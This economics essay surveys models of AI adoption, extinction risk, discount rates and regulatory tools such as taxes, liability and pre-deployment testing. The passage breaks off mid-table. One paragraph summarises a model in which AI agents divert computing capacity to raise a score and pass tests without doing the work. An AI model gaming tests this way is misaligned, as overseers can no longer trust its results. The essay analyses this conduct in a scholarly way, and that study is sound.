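In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave a randomly chosen group access to GPT-5 for the first 12 fraction problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. People who had used AI solved 57% of the last three, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout.

Part of that gap came from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this test by copying its answers, so weaker participants stayed in the AI group. In a second experiment with 667 people, the researchers based exclusions on an unaided test at the start, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% against 89%.

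These results show that using AI can lower people's unaided performance immediately afterwards. They don't show a lasting loss of ability, because each session took about 15 minutes and Liu and colleagues didn't test anyone later. Participants also received the same pay whether or not their answers were right, so some who had got used to AI may have tried less hard without it. In the second experiment, people who said they had asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, whereas those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. This fits Battu's view that the type of use matters, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

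Other experiments have had mixed results. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which earlier AI use did not detectably harm participants' performance once the AI was gone, and modestly improved it for the less educated. In a 2025 high-school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues, summarised in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), unrestricted AI help lowered students' later unaided performance. AI help that guided students through the problems largely avoided this harm.

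The best-known evidence from experienced workers concerns colonoscopy. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that only 19 doctors took part, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that other measures of the doctors' performance didn't fall significantly. These results are weak support for a model in which ability collapses over decades.

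### Waiting for news of a disaster

Acemoglu and Lensman study a technology that can spread through the whole economy and might cause a disaster, such as mass unemployment or widespread cyberattacks. In their numerical example, a planner initially sees a 20% chance of a disaster at some point. If one is coming, it has roughly a 5% chance of arriving each year, so every year without one makes her more confident that none is coming.

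When a disaster strikes, each sector that already uses the technology has a 50% chance of being unable to go back to the old one. A sector that gets stuck then suffers harm every year, between one and five times the value of what it produces. A sector should adopt once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. At first almost no sector should adopt, because the new technology is no better than the old one and the risk is high. As years pass without a disaster, the risk falls and the technology improves, so sectors adopt one after another, starting with those where the harm would be smallest.

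The table applies Acemoglu and Lensman's formula to a new technology that improves by 2.6% or 3.8% a year. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the planner discounts at 4%.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors using AI if it improves by 2.6% a year | Sectors using AI if it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
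| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption of the faster-growing technology starts earlier because it soon outperforms the old one, but it takes much longer to reach every sector. One reason is that Acemoglu and Lensman assume a more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong. At a discount rate of 4%, a harm that starts at one unit a year has a present value of 71 units if it grows at 2.6% forever, and 500 units if it grows at 3.8%. The benefits grow too, but most of them come so late that a planner who waits a few years loses only a small part of them. If harm didn't grow with the technology's capabilities, faster growth would be a weaker reason to wait, or none.

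Firms in the model also discount at 4%, so their choices differ from the planner's only because of the externality. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, a firm counts only the square root of the harm it causes, so it treats a harm of 4 as a harm of 2. If the technology improves by 2.6% a year, firms adopt it in every sector within 31 years, while the planner would take 43. Firms may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. A social media company could profit from AI that spreads disinformation, and so adopt early in a sector where the planner would adopt late.

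Impatient firms could produce a similar result. Firms that bore the whole harm but discounted at 6% would also finish adopting in 31 years, though more would adopt early: 27% after 20 years, compared with 7% of the firms that ignore part of the harm. A planner with a lower discount rate would adopt more slowly, taking 61 years at 3%. But the model can't be solved for a planner as patient as Stern, because the benefits would grow faster than she discounts them, so their total would be infinite. This happens because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that extra consumption is worth as much to rich people as to poor ones, so the discount rate has no growth term.

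### Learning through use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner learns just by waiting, but in Gans's model, society learns only if people use the system. If the system is harmful and 40% of people use it in the first of two periods, society has a 40% chance of finding out before the second.

Suppose the system brings a benefit of 10 units per period if everyone uses it, but may cause a harm of 40 units per period. The table gives the share of people who should use it in the first period when β is 0.6 and when it is 0.95. Gans models only a planner, so this example assumes that users decide together, bear the whole harm, and differ from the planner only in how much they discount.

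| Chance of harm | Can people stop later? | How society learns | Users, β = 0.6 | Planner, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | It doesn't | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | No | Laboratory tests that find half of harms | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | No | Through use | 78% | 68% |
| 26% | No | It doesn't | 0% | 0% |
| 26% | No | Through use | 46% | 47% |
| 37% | Yes | It doesn't | 0% | 0% |
| 37% | Yes | Through use | 0% | 100% |

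Learning through use favours early adoption most clearly when people can stop later. At a 37% chance of harm, trying the system brings an expected loss of 4.8 units in the first period, since 10 − 0.37 × 40 = −4.8. But there is a 63% chance that it proves safe and brings another 10 units in the second. The planner adopts because it values that prospect at 6.0 units, which exceeds the loss, while the less patient users value it at 3.8 and don't adopt. Patience favours adoption here because the expected loss comes first and the benefit of learning whether the system is safe comes later.

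If people can't stop using a system, adopting it to learn about it has a drawback, because everyone who uses a harmful system is stuck with it. At a 20% chance of harm, the system brings an average gain of 2 units per period, so without learning everyone should use it. With learning through use, some people should wait until the others have found out more. At a 26% chance, the system brings a small average loss, so nobody would use it without learning. Learning makes it worth letting nearly half of people try it. In Gans's summary, learning makes an optimistic planner more cautious and a pessimistic one less so.

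Laboratory tests work without users, so they give no reason to adopt early. At a 20% chance of harm, waiting gives up 2 units now and avoids an average loss of 3 units later. The planner values those 3 units at 2.85 and waits, but users value them at 1.8 and adopt. A patient planner therefore has more reason to wait when society can learn in a laboratory, but may have more reason to adopt when it can't. Gans expects laboratory tests to work better for physical products than for systems that change people's behaviour. Tests might show that generative AI makes it harder to assess students, but not how students and schools will adapt over the years.

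Real users decide separately, which creates a further externality. When one person tries a system, everyone else benefits from what she learns, but she has little reason to count that benefit. Externalities can therefore lead to too little early use as well as too much.

In both models, a period without visible harm counts as evidence of safety. That is reasonable for harms that people would notice, but much less so for the loss of ability that Battu describes, which stays hidden until circumstances change. Even 20 years of widespread use without visible harm would be weak evidence that people could still cope without AI. Someone would have to test them on unfamiliar problems without AI to find out, as Battu proposes.

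### Stricter planners with the same discount rate

Two recent models concern developers and investors rather than ordinary users. In both, the planner is stricter even though nobody discounts the future more steeply than she does.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do all human mental work. The first country to deploy it wins everything if the system is safe, but both suffer the same ruin if it isn't.

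Suppose that the prize for deploying first is worth 60, deployment costs 9, ruin would mean a loss of 500 for each country, and the system is 90% likely to be safe. A country that deploys first can expect 0.9 × 60 − 9 − 0.1 × 500, or −5. If its rival deploys first, it can expect −50, because it faces the same risk with no chance of the prize. Deploying first is better by 45, so the country does it even though it expects a loss. If the loss from ruin were 5,000, the two figures would be −455 and −500, and the difference would still be 45. The size of the catastrophe therefore doesn't affect the decision, and with these numbers a country will try to deploy first for any prize worth more than 10.

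A planner adds up both countries' losses, so she expects 54 − 9 − 100, or −55, and doesn't deploy. She would require a prize of at least 121. Even a country that had no rival and counted the full cost to itself would accept 66, because it would ignore the cost to the other. (If ruin also fell on people outside the two countries, she would require more.)

Tan notes that the result doesn't depend on how patient the countries are. If ruin would come decades later, a government with a lower discount rate would give it more weight, but it would do so regardless of which country went first. Patience could even speed up the race, since the prize also lies in the future. Concern about the catastrophe could speed it up too. If each country believes that its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80%, going first seems to reduce the risk of ruin by ten percentage points, which each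 country values at another 50 units.

The argument relies on each country assuming that the other will deploy. Each compares deploying first with deploying second and ignores the possibility that neither deploys. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the countries choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the harm from a misaligned system outweighs the advantage of being first. So the size of the catastrophe matters again if each side has reason to believe that the other will hold back.

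*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. The agents' objective includes both the firm's profit and a score they can raise by diverting capacity from useful work, for instance to pass a test without doing the job it was meant to measure. As agents divert more capacity in total, a loss that hits every firm becomes more likely.

An investor who installs more capacity takes wages and the risk of this loss as given. But when all investors expand, they bid up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and leads the agents to divert more. The greater risk of a loss reduces expected profits but not the score, so the agents divert even more. Each increase in diversion also makes the loss more likely. In the paper's example, investors install 1 unit of capacity, while the planner would install about 0.86.

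This result can reverse when there are two sectors. If makers of consumer devices install more AI capacity, they produce more devices and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software rises, which draws AI agents in the software industry back to useful work. In one example, this effect is strong enough that the planner wants more capacity in one sector than investors choose.

The gap between the capacity investors choose and the capacity the planner wants comes entirely from the externality, the risk that investors ignore. A planner more patient than investors would be less strict, because AI capacity costs money now and brings its benefits later. At the level investors choose in the one-sector example, the last unit of capacity costs 0.200 on the model's scale and brings society a benefit of 0.141. If investors had a β of 0.6 and the planner had a β of 0.95, the planner would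 value the same benefit at 0.223. She would then want more capacity than the market provides, even after counting the risk.

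## Extinction risk against the lasting benefits of AI

A patient planner gives a lot of weight to the centuries that extinction would destroy, but also to any permanent improvement AI makes to people's lives. Greater patience therefore leads her to prefer slower deployment in some cases and faster in others, and in one simple model it makes no difference.

### When the discount rate cancels out

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long a planner should run an AI that speeds up growth but might kill everyone. Each year of use raises consumption per person at a rate g and ends humanity with probability x. When the planner switches the AI off, consumption stays where it is. To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk happen at once. Running the AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT) and gives humanity an e^(−xT) chance of survival.

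If the planner runs the AI for one more year, people get extra consumption in every later year, but there is a chance x that they lose all their welfare in every later year. To value the gain and the loss over an endless future, she divides both yearly amounts by ρ, so ρ cancels. She should continue as long as

x · v(c) < g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life to someone who consumes c, measured in years of that person's consumption. (Formally, it is u(c) divided by u′(c)c.) Jones puts v at about 6 for the average American, who consumes $40,000 a year and for whom a year of life is worth about $250,000.

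As people grow richer, v rises, because extra consumption benefits them less and they have more to lose by dying. The planner stops when v reaches g/x. With g = 10%, that happens at v = 10 if x is 1% and at v = 5 if x is 2%.

| η | Years of use at x = 1% | Consumption rises by a factor of | Total extinction risk | Years of use at x = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
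| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

With log utility (η = 1), v rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must rise 55-fold for v to go from 6 to 10. With η = 2, a 57% increase is enough. At x = 2% the planner should never start, because v is already above 5. Jones says he made up both values of x, and the drop from 40 years of use to none between them is a good reason not to treat either result as advice.

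Users who discount at 3% and a planner who discounts at 0.1% would make the same choice in every row. They would also agree if the growth took years to arrive, because whenever they consider stopping, they compare a permanent gain with a permanent loss. But rich and poor people would disagree. With η = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a v of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for the same growth.

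### Launch now or wait ten years

The discount rate matters again if waiting makes the AI safer. Suppose launching a system now carries a one-off extinction risk of 10%, and ten years of safety research would cut this to 5%. In either case, if humanity survives, the system doubles everyone's yearly welfare forever, from 1 unit to 2.

Launching now gives an expected welfare of 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, in every future year. Waiting gives 1 a year for ten years and 0.95 × 2, or 1.9, after that. So waiting lowers expected welfare by 0.8 a year for ten years and raises it by 0.1 a year forever after.

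| | Launch now | Wait ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Users, ρ = 3% | 60.0 | 55.6 |
| Planner, ρ = 0.1% | 1,800 | 1,891 |

The users launch now and the planner waits. The verdict changes when 1 + 0.9e^(−10ρ) equals 1.8, at a ρ of about 1.2%.

The example leaves out other extinction risks. If AI has no effect on them, they add to the discount rate, as in the formula u/(ρ + M), and at 0.1% a year they wouldn't change the planner's decision. But a successful AI might remove them, for example by helping to prevent pandemics. Waiting would then expose humanity to them for ten more years. If AI would remove a risk of more than about 0.54% a year, waiting lowers humanity's overall chance of survival, and even a planner who doesn't discount should launch now.

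A patient planner can also favour launching a system that users would reject. Suppose the choice is now or never, the immediate extinction risk is again 10%, and success raises yearly welfare by only 20%, starting in 30 years. At a 3% discount rate, the future is worth 33.3 units without the AI and 32.4 with it, so users refuse. At 0.1%, it is worth 1,000 units without the AI and 1,075 with it, so the planner launches. Here the risk comes before the benefit, the reverse of the running example.

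### How long the gains last

In his simple model, Jones assumes that consumption would never grow without AI. In a fuller model, consumption would grow at 2% a year even without AI, and adopting AI brings a single, immediate extinction risk. He calculates the largest risk a planner should accept.

With η = 2, welfare has a ceiling. On a scale where death counts as zero, the average American's welfare is 6 a year, and no amount of consumption could raise it above 7. Even an AI that made consumption infinite overnight would therefore add only 1 unit a year at first. That gain would shrink over time, since ordinary growth doubles consumption about every 35 years and each doubling halves the distance to the ceiling, whereas the loss from extinction would be permanent.

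A lower discount rate, measured as ρ minus population growth, therefore makes this planner more cautious. At 2%, she would accept an extinction risk of up to 7.1% in exchange for infinite consumption. At 0.55%, she would accept up to 3.1%, and this limit approaches zero as the rate does.

The ceiling also affects the choice between launching and waiting. If success raised welfare by a sixth, from 6 to 7, instead of doubling it, waiting would be better at any ρ below 7.7%, so users who discount at 3% would wait too. At η = 2, higher consumption alone can't double an American's welfare, so the AI would also have to improve people's lives in some other way.

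AI might also help people live longer. Jones considers an AI that halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% and brings infinite consumption. The acceptable extinction risk rises from 7.1% to 30.4%, because extra years of life add welfare even when welfare within each year has reached its ceiling. When he lowers the discount rate as before, the acceptable risk rises to 91.2%, so patience now favours deployment.

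The 91.2% figure depends heavily on population growth. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. Combined with the lower discount rate, this faster growth brings total welfare so close to infinite that the planner would accept almost any gamble.

He also gives an example without endless population growth. The same number of people are born every year, and AI raises their lifespan from 100 to 200 years, which eventually doubles the population. A planner who adds up total welfare without discounting would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. Because the population takes a century to double, she would accept only 24% with a discount rate of 3%, and 49% with a rate of 0.1%. A lower discount rate still favours deployment, but by a much more believable amount than in the example with endless growth.

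Both results depend on counting total welfare. A planner who cares about average welfare at each date gains nothing from a larger population. If living longer doesn't make each year of life better, she would accept no extinction risk in exchange for longer lives, whatever the value of ρ. Jones also points out that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and they should accept less risk than his figures suggest.

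### How the curvature of utility changes the effect of patience

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner study an AI that takes over the economy and raises growth from 1.75% a year to between 5% and 40%. If its goals turn out to conflict with human survival, everyone dies at once. The table shows the highest chance of extinction a planner should accept in return for 30% growth.

| η | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
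|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

With η = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are. The AI's advantage over ordinary growth therefore widens every year, and a patient planner accepts more risk to get it. With η above 1, ordinary growth eventually catches up as people approach the ceiling, so the most patient planner accepts the least risk. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction, but their own figures support this only when η is 1 or less. (They also describe the risk at η = 1.5 and ρ = 3% as 0.0028%, but the probability they calculate is 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

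The very small figures for η = 1.5 and η = 2 rest on the doubtful assumption that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum they need to survive. That number looks like yearly consumption in dollars, with the minimum set at one dollar. At η = 1.5, people would then already have 99.5% of the highest possible welfare, so AI could hardly improve their lives. If they consume 50 times the minimum instead, the same formula gives an acceptable risk of 8.8% at ρ = 3% and 1.4% at ρ = 0.1%. A patient planner should still be more cautious than users, but the conclusion that almost no risk is acceptable depends on how far above the survival minimum people already consume.

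The effect of patience is more consistent when extinction comes later. Suppose the AI brings growth of 30% but is certain to kill everyone at a known date. With η = 1.5, a planner with ρ = 3% would accept the AI if that date is at least 196 years away. With ρ = 0.2%, she would require at least 3,567 years. With η = 1, the figures are 42 and 267 years. A lower ρ favours caution whichever η is right, because the benefits come before the harm.

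### Counting only people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped make extinction risk a serious subject, largely by emphasising how many people might live in the future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead asks what would be best for people who already exist. He compares launching a superintelligent AI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

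His first calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's yearly chance of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the one-off chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33%.

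Bostrom doesn't discount in this calculation. Someone who discounts at ρ and faces a yearly death rate of m values her remaining life at 1/(m + ρ), so the threshold falls to 93% when ρ is 0.1% and to 44% when ρ is 3%. A more patient person would accept more risk to launch, because the years at risk are near and most of the years gained are centuries away. But the threshold is high mainly because Bostrom leaves out people not yet born. In a population of constant size, births replace deaths, so longer lives add nothing to total welfare, and a planner who counts everyone would accept no extinction risk for longer lives alone.

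Whether the planner should wait ten years can also depend on whom she counts. If people alive today have 40 years left on average, their individual risk of death is 2.5% a year. A planner who counts only these people has to add that risk to ρ, which takes her above 1.2%, the point past which launching at once is better than waiting. She should then launch at once even if she has no pure time preference and the AI doesn't extend anyone's life.

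Bostrom then asks how long it is worth delaying the launch of the AI while safety research reduces the risk. In his basic model, the launch makes life longer but no better from year to year, so waiting doesn't postpone any pleasure for people who live to see the launch. It harms only those who die before they can benefit. Discounting reduces the value of the centuries they would miss, and so makes waiting more attractive.

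If life after the launch is also much better, each year of waiting delays a large improvement, which matters most to people who discount steeply. The table applies Bostrom's formulas to a risk that starts at 50% and that safety research reduces by a tenth each year.

| Quality of life after a successful launch | Best wait at ρ = 0.1% | Best wait at ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
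| Twice as good | 9.1 years | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 8.9 years | 4.1 years |

In this case, discounting shortens the wait instead of lengthening it if quality of life rises by more than about 23%. This threshold is lower when safety improves faster. Present bias, however, can lengthen the wait. Bostrom notes that people who shrink from an immediate danger might set a launch date and then postpone it each time it arrives.

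For most combinations of risk and safety progress, he recommends waiting a few years at most, because very fast progress soon makes the system safe and very slow progress makes waiting pointless. He expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study a finished system. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it.

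### Objections to Bostrom

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about. Bostrom's paper already presents the interests of existing people as one perspective among several, leaves the others for future work, and denies that his models alone support any particular policy. Haggstrom thinks these caveats make it too easy to disown the conclusion, and that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first. Leaving out future generations makes a large difference to the result, as the example of waiting ten years shows. Bostrom notes that his earlier work could justify very long delays when future people count.

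Haggstrom also doubts that Bostrom's models describe what people want. He thinks the average person would find it absurd to be asked what risk of dying in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, and wouldn't answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Bostrom partly allows for this by giving extra years less value when a life is already long. But with the curvature he takes from health economics, the threshold falls only from 97% to 93%. That curvature may not hold for lives of many centuries, which nobody has experienced. Someone who thinks living 1,400 years would be only twice as good as living 40 should accept a risk of at most 50%, and someone who thinks it would be only 5% better should accept less than 5%.

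Bostrom replies to a version of this view, on which a person has had a full life by about 70 and gains little from living longer. He suspects that this view reflects the illness and loneliness of old age, which a superintelligence might cure. In a study he cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but much weaker evidence that they would risk it for a chance of living for centuries.

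Haggstrom's remaining objection is that Bostrom does not discuss consent at all. Haggstrom would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence. Bostrom could reply that people often misunderstand their own interests, but this would invite the charge of paternalism that economists usually bring against patient planners. Anyone who defends the users' discount rate because governments should respect people's choices has the same reason to ask whether people would choose this gamble.

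### Paying for safety

Societies can also spend money to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will build advanced AI in any case. In his main example, η is 2 and a 1% risk of extinction arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk.

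American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption. With these assumptions, people should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, even if they care only about themselves. Jones finds this amount less strange when compared with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

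The discount rate has little effect on this result. Jones uses about 1% a year. In his formula, raising the rate to 3% lowers spending to about 14% of GDP, and cutting it to 0.1% raises spending to about 17%. The effect is small because he adopts the value of a life that policymakers already use and discounts it only over the ten years before the danger arrives.

Counting future people has a much larger effect. If people also value one future generation the size of the present population, spending rises to 29.5% of GDP. With ten such generations, the same formula gives about 49%. Spending grows more slowly than the number of generations because, with η = 2, each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last.

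Nobody knows how well safety spending works, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with a range of values for the risk and the effect of spending. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. An economist who thinks 15.8% is far too high should therefore question the assumptions about the risk and the effect of spending before questioning ρ. In most of the simulations, even impatient and selfish people would have reason to pay for safety, provided that others paid too.

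### Can faster progress lower the total risk?

Most of the models above treat extinction as a risk that comes with AI. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) consider the risk from technology as a whole and find that speeding up progress can make humanity's long-run survival more likely. In their first model, the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Faster progress lowers the total risk because fewer years are spent at each level, as long as technology eventually becomes safe enough for long-run survival to be possible. If technology never becomes that safe, a catastrophe is certain at any speed of progress.

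Suppose humanity faces an extinction risk of 0.2% a year for 50 years, then 1% a year for 25 years while it masters a dangerous technology, and no risk after that. Its chance of surviving is 70%. A sudden leap in technology that skipped the first 50 years would raise that chance to 78%, but the most dangerous period would start now. Welfare is constant at 1 unit a year, so the leap has no benefit other than the higher chance of survival. At a ρ of 3%, the future is worth 30.6 units without the leap and 28.1 with it, so users prefer slow progress. At 0.1%, it is worth 719 without the leap and 781 with it, so the more patient planner prefers the leap.

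That model assumes later technology will be safer. In a second model, every advance makes the world more dangerous unless people give up some consumption for safety. As people grow richer, this sacrifice hurts less and their lives are worth more to them, so they choose to spend more on safety. The yearly risk therefore first rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the planner discount at any rate, but whether humanity has a chance of long-run survival depends on η, because people give up enough consumption only if utility is sufficiently curved.

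The argument for speed is weaker if making technology safe takes time, however fast technology advances. In one of their own examples, the yearly risk is the level of technology multiplied by a factor for safety progress, (1 + t)^(−2), which depends only on time. Humanity has a 13.5% chance of surviving forever if technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, but no chance if it grows as (1 + t)^1.5. People who want to pause AI often assume something similar, since they expect researchers and governments to use the extra years to make it safer. How much patience favours a pause therefore depends on whether researchers and governments would make that progress without more advanced AI to study.

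Faster progress also doesn't reduce risk when the danger comes from each new invention rather than from the time spent at a given level of technology. If each invention carries a fixed risk, inventing faster only brings the same risks forward. In the choice between launching now and waiting ten years, the 10% risk comes from the launch itself, so launching sooner doesn't reduce it.

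## From a lower social rate to AI policy

If a government adopts a lower discount rate, users of an AI system will still discount at 3%. To change their behavior, the government has to change what they pay or what they are allowed to do. Economists usually start with a tax.

### The corrective tax

In the running example, users bear a tenth of the harm of 100 units. The tax should equal the whole harm at the planner's rate of 0.1%, minus the part that users already count:

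100e^(−0.001 × 50) − 10e^(−0.03 × 50) = 95.1 − 2.2 = 92.9

Users then compare a benefit of 50 with a total cost of 95.1, as the planner does, and don't deploy. Any tax above 47.8 would also stop them, but the full tax leads other users to make the planner's choice too. Someone who would gain 100 units from the system would pay the tax and deploy it, and the planner would approve.

The tax also has to account for later benefits. If the system would bring people other than its users a benefit of 60 units 50 years from now, the planner would subtract its present value, which she puts at 57.1 units. The tax would fall to 35.8 units and users would deploy the system, which by her estimate would leave society 12 units better off.

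The government also has to collect the tax at the start. If it waited until year 50, when the harm arrives, it would have to charge 416 units for users to count the bill as 92.9. (Correcting the externality alone would take only 20.1 units now.)

### When nobody can pay

A tax works less well against a catastrophe. With ρ and the extinction risk M both at 0.1%, humanity's future is worth 500 years of present welfare. The tax on a system with a one in 10,000 chance of ending humanity would then be about 18 days of everyone's welfare. No company could pay that, so the tax would work as a ban. If the chance were one in a million, the right tax would be a hundred times smaller, and nobody can estimate such risks well enough to say which of the two probabilities is correct.

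Under liability, a developer pays for harm after it happens, so the government doesn't have to estimate the risk in advance. But a developer can't lose more than it owns. Suppose it has assets worth 20 units and its system has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100 units, but the developer expects to pay only 2, so it would deploy the system for a profit of 5. If the harm would come in 50 years and the developer discounts at 3%, it counts the expected payment as less than half a unit. Compulsory insurance would help, up to the amount insurers can pay. After extinction there would be no courts and no victims to compensate. Liability is therefore better suited to harms that are moderate, appear early and have an obvious cause.

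The government can instead require a test before it approves a system, which works even if the developer has no money. In the two-period example from the section on irreversible harm, a planner with a discount factor of 0.95 values deploying now at 11.9 and waiting a period to learn whether the system is harmful at 13.3. Suppose a quick, free test catches half of harmful systems and never rejects a safe one. Deploying only if the system passes is worth 16.1. Even if the test caught only just over a sixth of harmful systems, using it would be better than waiting, because waiting gives up the early benefit of every safe system.

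Users with a discount factor of 0.6 who bore the whole harm would want the test too. It raises the system's value from 11.2 to 13.3 at their own discount factor, so a planner can defend it to them without mentioning discount rates. If they bore only a tenth of the harm, they would skip the test, since even a harmful system would be worth using to them. The government would then have to make the test compulsory because of the externality, not because users are impatient.

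Limits by sector are useful when the same system is much more dangerous in some uses than in others. Suppose two sectors would each gain 50 units from it, and the planner puts the harm to others at 20 in one and 200 in the other. A single tax below 50 lets both adopt it, and a higher one stops both. A ban in the second sector alone lets only the first adopt it, as the planner would choose. Acemoglu and Lensman show that taxes set separately for each sector can achieve the planner's choice, while a uniform tax generally can't. A ban also requires less information than a tax, because the government only has to know that the harm in the second sector exceeds the benefit. But sector limits are little help if the danger comes from building the system, or if the system can spread beyond the sector that adopted it.

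A general delay is the crudest of these policies because it holds back safe systems along with harmful ones. It makes the most sense when no good test exists, the danger isn't confined to particular uses, and people can use the time to learn something or make the system safer.

### Saving and the rest of the economy

A planner who thinks people discount too steeply has no reason to apply that belief only to AI. People who discount at 3% also save too little by the planner's standards. Barrage (2018), in *Be careful what you calibrate for*, works out the best environmental and tax policies together for a government that discounts welfare less than households do. She finds that such a government needs both a high carbon price and fundamental changes to tax policy, in particular a subsidy for saving.

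The Ramsey rule gives a rough size for the subsidy. With growth of 2% and η = 1, households invest until the return on capital falls to 5%, while a planner with a ρ of 0.1% would invest until it fell to 2.1%. To get households to hold that much capital, she has to add 2.9 percentage points to their return every year, which is the difference between their ρ and hers. If capital earns a third of national income before wear and tear, and 5% of the capital wears out each year, the capital stock would rise from 3.3 to 4.7 years of income and the subsidy would cost about 14% of income every year. Few people who call for a near-zero discount rate in climate or AI policy have proposed anything like this.

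A government that applies the lower social rate to AI harm but leaves saving alone may do no good. Suppose a family line has an income of 1,000 now, can double its savings by the next period, and gives later welfare a weight of 0.6, with logarithmic utility (η = 1). An AI system will cost the family 100 units of consumption in the next period, and a ban would cost it 60 now.

| | Saving | Consumption now | Consumption later |
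|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 406 | 594 | 713 |
| Ban | 353 | 588 | 705 |

A planner with a discount factor of 0.95 values the later loss at 79 units of present consumption, so the ban seems worthwhile. But once the family no longer expects the loss, it saves less and ends up consuming less in both periods. Later consumption rises only if the government also keeps the family's saving from falling. Even then, the government would do better to have the family save the extra 60, which would grow to 120, than to use a ban that prevents a loss of 100.

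The example relies on a family that foresees the harm and can make up for it by saving. Many users do neither, and saving can't protect anyone from extinction. If a policy removes a risk of extinction, people may even save more, because they are more likely to live to spend the money.

Barrage also compares what such a planner would gain from improving only carbon taxes, only taxes on capital or only taxes on work. The ranking of the three changes over a standard range of assumptions. Marginal Revolution's *Lint Barrage on climate change and capital taxation* (2019) concludes that people's intuitions about climate change, discount rates and taxes may be inconsistent. The same may be true of AI, so a government that can do only one thing for later generations can't assume that AI regulation is the right choice.

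### A lower rate for AI alone?

The ethical argument for a low ρ does not support a special rate for AI. If welfare matters no less when it comes later, the same is true for pensions and railways. A special rate could also distort decisions about AI itself if officials applied it only to the harms. In the version of the running example with a later benefit of 60, an official who discounted the harm at 0.1% and the benefits at 3% would count 95.1 units of harm and 63.4 of benefit, and would reject a system that the patient planner accepts.

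Freeman and Groom recommend against giving any British government department its own discount rate. They would let rates vary only with how far in the future a benefit is and how closely it tracks the whole economy. They would account for a project's other special features when estimating its costs and benefits.

The second of these exceptions may matter for AI. Most public projects do the most good when people are already well off. A new railway, for example, carries more passengers in a boom. A project that brings its benefits in a disaster helps people when they are poor and value extra consumption more. With Freeman and Groom's η of 1.25, a unit of consumption does 2.4 times as much good after incomes have halved. They therefore recommend a lower rate for what they call social insurance, such as preparing for pandemics or preventing the largest terrorist attacks. A measure that prevented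 an AI system from causing an economic collapse would seem to qualify too. This is a good argument for a lower consumption rate (r), but it applies to only some AI harms and leaves ρ unchanged.

### What official guidance prescribes

Governments use discount rates much higher than 0.1%, partly because they discount money and so include a growth term. The table shows the present value of a loss of 100 units of consumption in 50 years at some official and recommended rates, compounded yearly.

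| Guidance | Rate | Loss counts for |
|---|---|---|
| UK, before the 2026 cut | 3.5% for 30 years, then 3% | 19.7 |
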